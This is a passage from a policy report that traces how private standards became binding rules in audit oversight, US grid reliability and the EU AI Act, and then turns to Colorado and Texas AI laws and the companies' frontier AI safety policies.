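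The case for giving the SEC more of the enforcement work is stronger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the board's disciplinary cases secret until the board reaches a final decision, which gives firms a reason to delay. The SEC's cases have no such restriction. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new SEC enforcement group for audit cases may become the main authority on auditor misconduct. The SEC official in charge of the group has said there is room for both bodies, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. The board is still involved in enforcement, and on 10 November 2026 it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units, as Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*.

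The SEC has taken much closer control of the board. SEC chairman Paul Atkins removed Williams in July 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. It then appointed four new members. The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019.

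Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audit files mainly to confirm that the system works. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes his argument that inspectors now examine a limited set of audits and infer too much from them about the whole firm. His criticism is fair, because a sample of files can miss a fault that affects the firm's other clients. But a system can appear sound and still produce bad audits, so the change will be safe only if inspectors keep checking enough files to detect them.

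### Better audits or gentler inspections?

The board's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. At the Big Four, this share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, examines these figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Kramer puts the probability that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at about 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young alone. The second figure is somewhat too low because it covers the firm with the steepest fall of the four. Adjusting for that raises the probability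 to roughly 1 in 1,500, so chance is still a poor explanation.

Something else must have changed: the audits, the way inspectors chose them, or officials' willingness to publish criticism. Kramer suspects the third. The board dated all four firms' previous reports 26 February 2025, but dated the new ones between 21 May and 22 July 2026, with Ernst & Young's last. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and one large law firm had advised that there had never been a better time to do so. The chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer admits this explanation is speculative, and the law keeps the drafts confidential.

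The earlier fall, from 26% to 20%, is easier to believe. The board published those results in March 2025, while Williams was still in charge and pressing for tougher inspections and enforcement. It also released a staff study of that improvement, but released no such study of the much larger improvement in 2026.

There is fairly strong evidence that inspections changed the firms' behaviour over the longer period. Firms that received bad reports hired people who knew how to avoid them, and KPMG staff broke the rules to get the list of audits that inspectors would examine. Neither response makes much sense if inspections were a formality. It is less certain how much more accurate company accounts became as a result.

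The board's staff, which includes many people from the Big Four, still reported serious deficiencies in about a quarter of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023. That record fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture charge, that former Big Four staff protect their old employers. The charge is stronger against the people above them. The board took until 2007 to discipline a Big Four firm, when it fined Deloitte $1 million, and the SEC can replace the board's members and cut its budget. Audit committees could help settle the question about the 2025 results by asking their auditors, who are free to answer, what changed between the draft and final reports, and Congress could demand the reports themselves.

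## The power grid: a voluntary council becomes the enforcer

Congress went further with the power grid than with company audits by giving legal power to an existing private organisation, along with its rules, staff and committees. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) relied on utilities' goodwill from 1968 until 2007, when it gained the power to fine them.

NERC's rules cover the "bulk power system", meaning the power stations, high-voltage lines and control rooms that supply electricity to local networks.

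### Rules without penalties

The industry set up NERC in response to a 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest to make utilities comply. They had some reason to, because electricity flows along every available path and one company's failure can overload its neighbours' lines.

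NERC's central rule, the "N-1 criterion", requires operators to run the grid so that losing its most important line or generator would not overload the rest. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 400 megawatts (MW) in an emergency. Together they could carry 1,200 MW, but if one failed at that load, the other two would have to carry 600 MW each. The operator must therefore limit the total to 800 MW. If a line then fails, the operator has 30 minutes to reduce the total to 400 MW, so that the last line could carry the full load if a second one failed.

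In this example, the rule leaves a third of the capacity idle on a normal day. A utility that ignores it can sell more power, while its neighbours bear part of the risk. NERC's standards were of the kind Cihon calls "enforced", but they had no enforcer.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

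The failures began in northern Ohio, in the area controlled by the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and three major lines failed that afternoon after touching them. Its monitoring computers had also failed, so its operators did not understand how weak the system had become. The remaining lines overloaded, and shortly after four o'clock the failures spread beyond Ohio.

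The investigators reported seven violations of NERC's rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It did not restore the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, did not warn its neighbours, did not use its analysis software to assess the danger, and lacked monitoring equipment that would alert its operators. The other three involved MISO and PJM, organisations that oversaw reliability across wider areas. MISO used out-of-date data and did not warn others, and the two had no joint procedure for a problem near their shared boundary.

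None of the seven violations concerned trees, because NERC's rules defined no requirements for managing them. Yet NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists contact with trees among the factors it shared with earlier blackouts. In 35 years, the voluntary system had not produced a clear rule for a hazard that engineers knew about.

The Task Force attributed this partly to how NERC worked. Utilities paid dues to ten regional councils, which funded NERC's budget of $13 million a year. NERC audited utilities, but they did not have to correct the faults it found. Many of its rules were vague, and the investigators held the companies that drafted and voted on the rules at least as responsible as NERC.

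Their first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. NERC and many utilities already wanted this, and bills to do it were already before Congress, so the blackout mainly made the change more urgent.

### What Congress allowed each body to do

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created the present system, which the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* sets out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but give them a fair say in choosing its directors.

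The organisation files each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is reasonable, fair and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to the organisation's technical expertise, but not to its views on how a standard affects competition. FERC must send back any standard it rejects. It can also order the organisation to submit a standard on a particular subject, but the act does not let FERC write the standard itself. Each body can therefore block the other, and some proposals to license private AI assessors divide the work in a similar way.

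FERC has more power over enforcement. The private organisation can fine a company after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, but the fine can't take effect until 31 days after FERC receives the case. FERC can change or cancel the fine, and it can also punish companies itself. The organisation may delegate enforcement to regional bodies if FERC approves.

Congress also limited what the standards can cover. They can govern how companies operate existing equipment and design new equipment, but they can't require anyone to build a power station or power line, or require a region to have enough generating capacity.

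### The council keeps its people

NERC was the only applicant. FERC had allowed 60 days to apply, and a rival probably could not have assembled a set of standards and the engineers to maintain them in that time. FERC's *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) approved the application on 20 July 2006. The council merged into a new corporation with the same initials.

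The people stayed almost the same. NERC had a staff of just over 50 and nearly 1,000 industry volunteers on its committees, and it expected to keep relying on both. Its board became the new corporation's first board. The regional councils, by then eight, were expected to become the regional enforcers. One of them, ReliabilityFirst, had replaced the council that the Task Force criticised for not checking FirstEnergy's practices.

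Alcoa, an aluminium producer and a large user of electricity, wanted the board to resign. The old NERC had chosen the directors before anyone had tested whether it met the act's standard of independence. FERC preferred continuity and pointed out that every seat would come up for election under the new rules by 2009.

Alcoa also objected to using industry volunteers in audits. The worry was reasonable, since an engineer who reviews another utility this year may be reviewed by that utility's engineers next year. But the grid had about 140 control areas in 2004, too many for such a small staff to examine closely. More than 350 volunteers had joined on-site reviews since February 2004.

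FERC reduced the regional councils' influence. NERC's plan would have given them about a quarter of the votes on the committee that elects its board, and FERC ruled that this was too much. NERC would now be funded by a charge based on how much electricity each area used, and FERC would approve its budget.

### Order 693: approve first, repair later

NERC submitted 107 standards for approval. In March 2007 FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), known as Order 693, approved 83 but ordered significant improvements to 56 of those. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. Only 27 standards, about a quarter of those submitted, became mandatory without an order for significant changes.

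FERC approved flawed standards because most utilities were already following them voluntarily, and rejecting them would have left no standard in place. It eased the move to mandatory standards by telling NERC and the regional bodies to focus at first on the most serious violations.

FERC was more careful in adopting these standards than OSHA had been in 1971. FERC had mainly been an economic regulator, but its staff had reviewed each proposed standard and published their concerns in May 2006. The order then specified what NERC should fix, whereas the audit board had promised only in general terms to review the standards it inherited.

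Even so, the repairs took a long time. In a later rule, FERC reported that NERC had dealt with many of its instructions but more than 150 were still outstanding. FERC withdrew 41 of these, expecting little or no effect on reliability. Some of the original instructions were evidently not worth the work, which is a risk when a regulator orders dozens of changes at once.

### A tree standard and its fines

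The Task Force had asked for enforceable rules on keeping trees away from power lines. NERC's standard on the subject, FAC-003-1, became binding on 18 June 2007, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained*.

A year later NERC sent FERC its first 37 penalty notices, based on decisions by the regional bodies (FERC, *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty*, 2008). The fines came to $255,000, all for violations of the tree standard, according to The Electricity Forum's *NERC submits first set of violation notices*. Baltimore Gas and Electric faced $180,000 of that. Adams (2008) reported in *BGE fined over trees* that some lawmakers had criticised the company that year for trimming trees too aggressively.

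White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* show that the Baltimore company had reported itself for failing to keep the clearance its own vegetation plan required. Another utility, Associated Electric, paid nothing because its violation happened during the transition to mandatory standards and posed no serious risk to the grid.

Trees have continued to cause power line outages. In September 2018 an Ohio Valley Electric Corporation line sagged into a 30-foot cedar and was out of service for four and a half hours. NERC (2021) blamed ineffective inspections. The company agreed to pay $300,000 without admitting the violations, and in November 2021 FERC declined to review the settlement, according to Troutman Energy Report.

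The company's network had 705 miles of these high-voltage lines, so the fine was about $425 a mile. That may be less than the cost of inspecting the whole network more carefully, and the fine came three years after the failure. Bad publicity and the duty to correct the fault probably deter utilities too, but the fine alone looks small compared with the billions the blackout cost.

The standard is now in its fifth version, which requires companies to keep vegetation at least a minimum distance from their lines. Older versions still apply to past violations. In July 2025 NERC (2025) issued a penalty notice to a wind farm, Grande Prairie Wind, after vegetation caused an outage on the line connecting it to the grid. A June 2026 notice from PJM (2026) concerns lower-voltage lines, which the standard covers if losing them could cause failures to spread.

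### Has the grid become more reliable?

In August 2024 NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, still described the 2003 blackout as the largest North America had experienced, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if blackouts on that scale happen on average once every 38 years (the gap between 1965 and 2003), the chance of going 21 years without one by luck is 58%. A smaller cascade also blacked out San Diego in September 2011.

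The system has been slow to deal with newer dangers. FERC moved eight proposed cybersecurity standards into a separate proceeding. It approved them in January 2008 but ordered extensive changes, and a thoroughly revised set did not take effect until July 2016. A process that takes years is better suited to hazards such as trees than to cyberattacks, because attackers can change their methods much faster.

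The harm from delay is clearer with cold weather. In February 2011 a freeze disabled power stations in Texas, and the staff of FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. The advice was still voluntary in February 2021, when a much worse freeze hit the state. Its grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW to prevent a total collapse. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements in August 2021, ten years after the staff's recommendation.

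The 2005 act could not have prevented the whole disaster, because many power stations ran short of gas and the act does not cover gas wells or pipelines. It also leaves decisions about generating capacity to others. But it does cover the operation of existing power stations, including those in Texas, so NERC could have proposed a winter standard much earlier. FERC could also have ordered one, so the industry was not solely responsible for the delay.

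### When the industry votes no

Companies and other interested parties vote on a proposed standard before it reaches NERC's board. FERC saw in 2006 that this vote could obstruct its orders, and told NERC to find a way to produce FERC-ordered standards on time. NERC later adopted Section 321 of its rules, which FERC approved in March 2011. The section lets the board take special action when the usual process fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered.

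The board first used this power in August 2024, more than 13 years later. The dispute concerned solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. During a brief disturbance, an inverter may disconnect a plant just when the grid needs its power. FERC had ordered a standard for "ride-through", or staying connected, with a deadline of 4 November 2024. The draft failed several ballots, and NERC's board stepped in because it doubted the usual process would meet the deadline. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) set out the disputed issues in September.

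The resulting standard exempts existing plants that would need new hardware to comply. In January 2025, FERC proposed to approve it but wanted two reports on the exemptions to judge how much they weakened it (FERC, 2025). It approved the standard that July, in a rule published alongside a related standard for conventional generators (FERC, 2025). FERC did not have to write the standard itself, but only because NERC's board was willing to intervene.

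The best argument for letting the industry vote is that its engineers know which rules will work. A "no" vote can reveal that equipment can't do what a draft requires. Participation also brings in far more expertise than NERC's staff could supply. And because the grid crosses the border into Canada, where FERC has no authority, it gives Canadian companies a say in the standards.

The voting system also gives some weight to people outside the power companies. In 2006 it had nine segments, including large customers, small customers and government bodies. Florida's regional council complained that these three groups made up 9% of registered voters but controlled a third of the vote, giving each of their members about five times the influence of other voters. Northern Indiana, a power company, argued that groups exempt from the standards might vote for them without properly weighing the costs.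 FERC was reassured by complaints in both directions, but they do not prove the balance was right.

The case against the vote is that companies can use it to delay or weaken rules that would cost them money. FERC warned in Order 693 that a standard must do more than reflect the "lowest common denominator" of what the participants will accept. Failed ballots show only part of this problem, because drafters who expect opposition may weaken a proposal before anyone votes. The board did not use Section 321 for 13 years, which could mean that the threat of using it worked or that NERC avoided proposals the industry would reject.

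A sensible rule would keep the ballot as a test of whether a standard is workable, but let the board decide after a fixed deadline. Section 321 comes close to this for standards that FERC has ordered, but it doesn't address dangers that FERC has overlooked. The trustees who must overrule the voters also depend for re-election on a committee that NERC's members choose.

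## Formal AI standards in European and US state law

In the five historical cases, private rules mostly existed before the government adopted them. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, before private committees had written the technical standards it relies on. Most of these standards are still unfinished, and waiting for them has already delayed part of the law. Two American states instead referred to existing documents, although none of these had been written to serve as law.

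### Requirements first, details later

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products through what it called the "New Approach". Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for sensitive decisions such as hiring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a level that developers can test against.

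In a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the European Commission, the EU's executive, described how a standard supplies the missing detail:

1. The Commission sends a request to recognised standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye.
2. A committee drafts the standard and opens it to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry. The national members then normally hold a formal vote.
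3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which makes it a "harmonised" standard.
4. Firms that follow the cited standard gain the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

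Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, have an extra reason to want the standards. Those that apply the standards in full can assess their own systems instead of paying an outside body to do it.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked for the standards to be delivered by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. The Commission then updated the request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026.

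The request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for assessing a system. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports that JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The number published is a poor measure of progress on the requested topics, because it includes documents such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

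One reason for the delay was the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

The committee also could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that ISO and its electrical counterpart published in 2023 on how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission decided that it was unsuitable for Article 17 of the act, on quality management, because it uses "risk" in a different sense and has a different aim. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas the act is meant to protect the people the company's products affect. This was a sound reason not to adopt it, but it meant that a new standard had to be written from scratch.

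In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work. They now publish a draft without a formal vote if it passes its enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The two bodies also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller drafting group, and several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, as the law firm CMS reports.

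This shortcut disadvantages people outside the committee. The Commission has pointed to the enquiry as the stage at which any stakeholder can review a draft and comment. Under the faster procedure, a serious mistake found at that stage may still be in the text when it gains legal effect. OSHA's experience suggests that outside comments are worth reading before a decision is final, since they persuaded the agency to keep two rules on overloaded floors that it had planned to revoke.

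Some drafts are very late even at the faster pace. The enquiry on the draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight was due in February 2025 but began on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives an expected publication date of 30 May 2027.

### The digital omnibus

The act's main rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the "digital omnibus" on AI, that would have made the start date depend on when standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

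The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the act lists, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delays to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

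Fixed dates were the better choice. If the law had waited for the standards, a committee that includes the regulated firms could have delayed it by failing to agree. With a fixed date, a missing standard mostly hurts those firms, which must then prove compliance without it, so they have a reason to finish it. But that incentive is weaker now that the EU has shown it will move a date when the standards are late.

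The delay also lets some systems avoid the rules permanently. If a developer lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The omnibus therefore gave developers another 16 months to launch systems under this exemption. The effect depends on how often developers redesign their products. Many AI systems change quickly, but a developer may not need to redesign a hiring tool that sells well.

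Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate, a fallback that FERC lacks in its dealings with NERC. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The omnibus adds to the standards bodies' workload by directing the Commission to request further standards for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

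By early December 2026 only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gave a presumption of conformity. It was approved in June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal that autumn, which links it to Article 17. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and is also cited within a few months, developers will have perhaps three months to apply it before December.

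The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and relies on a code of practice for them.

### From Article 9 to the draft on risk management

Article 9 of the act requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, first through design, until it judges the remaining risk "acceptable", a level the act does not define.

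The draft standard for this article, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. It turns the article into a sequence of tasks. The developer writes a policy and sets criteria for acceptable risk, then lists hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each, and compares these estimates with the criteria. Next, the developer adds controls, verifies that they work, and evaluates the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole. The developer keeps the records in a risk management file and continues to collect information after the product is on sale.

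The draft is much more usable than the article, because an assessor can check whether the file exists, whether the developer tested its controls and whether it set its criteria properly. But the draft requires developers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it leaves "acceptable", the act's hardest word, undefined.

Suppose two companies sell software that shortlists job applicants. Each product screens 50,000 men and 50,000 equally qualified women a year, and shortlists 30% of the men. The first company accepts a gap of two percentage points between men and women, and the second accepts six. If each product just meets its company's limit, the first shortlists 28% of the women, or 1,000 fewer women than men a year, and the second shortlists 24%, or 3,000 fewer. The second company could cite in its defence an American rule of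 thumb that treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination, because 24% is exactly four fifths of 30%.

Both companies could probably conform to the draft if they followed the process and documented their reasons. Laws against discrimination would still apply, and a regulator could challenge the second company. But once the Official Journal cites the standard, the regulator would have to rebut a presumption of conformity.

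The committee seems to have taken this approach from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. It works fairly well for medical devices because an outside body reviews all but the least risky ones and can question the manufacturer's choice. Under the AI Act, the developer of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so its choice doesn't get that outside review.

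The Commission will have to decide whether this is good enough. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Under the checklist, requirements about the product are also preferable to requirements about the company's competence or resources, but the draft has whole clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence. The difficulty comes partly from the act itself, because Article 9 requires a process, and a standard can hardly describe a process without describing the organisation that runs it.

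### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, published a report on JTC 21 in early 2025. According to the report, over half of the members were employees of companies and consultancies. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

The Commission's reply cites a March 2025 questionnaire with nearly the opposite result, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The two claims may both be right, because a questionnaire counts only the people who answer it, and a self-employed consultant could be counted as an "independent" in one and as industry in the other.

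Nobody outside the committee can settle the matter, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and its member list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission holds no official statistics. The standards bodies' code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part or who they work for.

The best-documented participants are four organisations that the EU pays to represent wider interests in standards work of every kind:

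| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

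This is a stronger position than workers or consumers had on ASME's first boiler committee or on the ANSI board whose standards OSHA copied. But a seat only helps a group that can afford to fill it for years. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, their cost and a shortage of skills still limit what these organisations can do, while a large AI company has none of those problems.

CEN and CENELEC replied to the criticism in an annex to the Commission's letter. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and they pointed to the public enquiry as the chance for everyone else to take part. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. This outreach is welcome, but it doesn't let the public see which company asked for a clause.

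Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rightly objected that this would exclude every company that develops AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The objection is much weaker against just publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients, because that would exclude nobody.

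Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them or vote. The Commission can hire outside consultants to review finished standards, but for AI it decided to use its own staff. The Commission therefore has people who can disagree with the committee, as they did when they criticized its drafts in 2025.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how.

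### The right to read a harmonised standard

Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that won the American case on standards in federal regulations, also brought a case in Europe. It and another group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

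On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that decision. It had held in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It now ruled that people must have free access to the law, which created an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews 2024). As in the American case, the court left copyright in the standards in place, but it decided that the Commission could not use it as a reason to refuse the request.

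The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it, because a draft has no legal effect. On that reading, a citizen can now ask for EN 18286 but not for the draft risk management standard or committee minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission's reading is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to see a standard only after the best time to change it has passed.

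### Colorado and Texas

American states could use the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, without waiting for a committee to write standards. The framework groups AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is a federal agency, but more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework, including companies, universities and civil society groups. NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use, and it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

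Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company that used such a system had to run a risk management programme, and the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 were benchmarks for whether the programme was reasonable. The act also gave a company a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with one of the two documents or a recognised equivalent.

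Colorado was willing to rely on the same ISO standard that the Commission rejected for Article 17, partly because it used the standard for a different purpose. Colorado treated it as evidence of care and still required the company to fix the problem. But the Commission's criticism applies in Colorado too, since a company can manage AI well by its own criteria and still treat applicants unfairly.

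The act also referred to the latest version of the NIST framework, so a federal revision could have changed its meaning without a vote in Colorado. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which Colorado had chosen as a guide to preventing discrimination.

The Colorado legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions before the original took effect. As a result, no court had to decide what complying with either document meant.

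The Texas act of 2025 took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

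This safe harbour is probably less important than it sounds, because several of the main Texas prohibitions apply only to intentional conduct. A risk management framework helps a company avoid accidents, but a company that never meant to discriminate already has a good defence. The safe harbour is more likely to matter indirectly, because lawyers will recommend a framework that the statute names, and companies that operate in several states will tend to adopt it everywhere.

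### The second-best case for private standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the most developed defence of this kind of borrowing. Mueller and Yoo accept that an ideal system would be expert, quick to adapt, cheap to enforce and accountable to voters, but argue that these aims conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for instance, and detailed rules go out of date. The people who understand the technology best often have different interests from the public, and those who could speak for the public often lack technical knowledge. Since no institution can reach the ideal, they argue that private standards should be compared with real government regulation, and they think the standards do better on structure, expertise, speed and international reach.

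The logic is right, and it fits several of the earlier cases. Auditors in 2003 needed some set of rules, and the profession's were the only complete ones. The comparison is harder to apply to AI, because Mueller and Yoo's main examples of traditional regulation are the EU's AI Act and new state laws such as Colorado's. Both relied on standards, so they are better evidence about combining standards with regulation than about government acting alone.

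The European record also weakens the claim about speed. The committee received its request in May 2023 and three and a half years later had completed one standard with legal effect. In that time the EU finished writing the act and then amended it. Mueller and Yoo could fairly attribute the delay to the legal mandate, since ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 without one. But the Commission then found that ISO's standard did not do what the law required. Committees seem to lose much of their speed advantage when they have to meet a legislature's requirements rather than set their own.

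A more basic objection is that nobody elected the committee's engineers to make choices that require judgement. This follows from ACUS's 1978 distinction between technical standards and those that embody judgement. It takes judgement to decide how many qualified women a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and how to weigh that against a cheaper hiring process. Adding more civil society members would improve the discussion, but they would be unelected too.

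JTC 21 has partly accepted this by declining to set acceptable levels of risk. Unfortunately, that leaves the choice to the developer, which has the most to gain from a lenient answer, instead of returning it to the legislature. A single limit for every kind of AI would make no sense, but the Commission could use common specifications to set limits for particular uses, starting with those where the harm is easy to count. For hiring software, it could set a maximum gap in results between groups of equally qualified applicants, and the committee would specify how to measure it.

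## Company safety policies become AI law

The EU's standards committee had to write much of its text from scratch, but for the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers could start from the frontier safety policies that AI companies had already published. In each policy, a company explains how it will test its strongest models. Its central commitment is to apply protections it named in advance if the tests show that a model has a dangerous capability.

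### An if-then promise

The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. The policy worked as follows:

1. Anthropic named a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
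2. It tested its models for signs of that capability.
3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. These included filters against misuse and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to wait.

Anthropic's safety policy had force because the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

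Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that it would eventually inform legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that followed Anthropic.

Safeguards have been easier to build than tests of a model's risk. Anthropic activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, but Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

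### From Seoul to New York

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a joint pledge that no government could enforce. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, counts 20 signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and withhold any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds.

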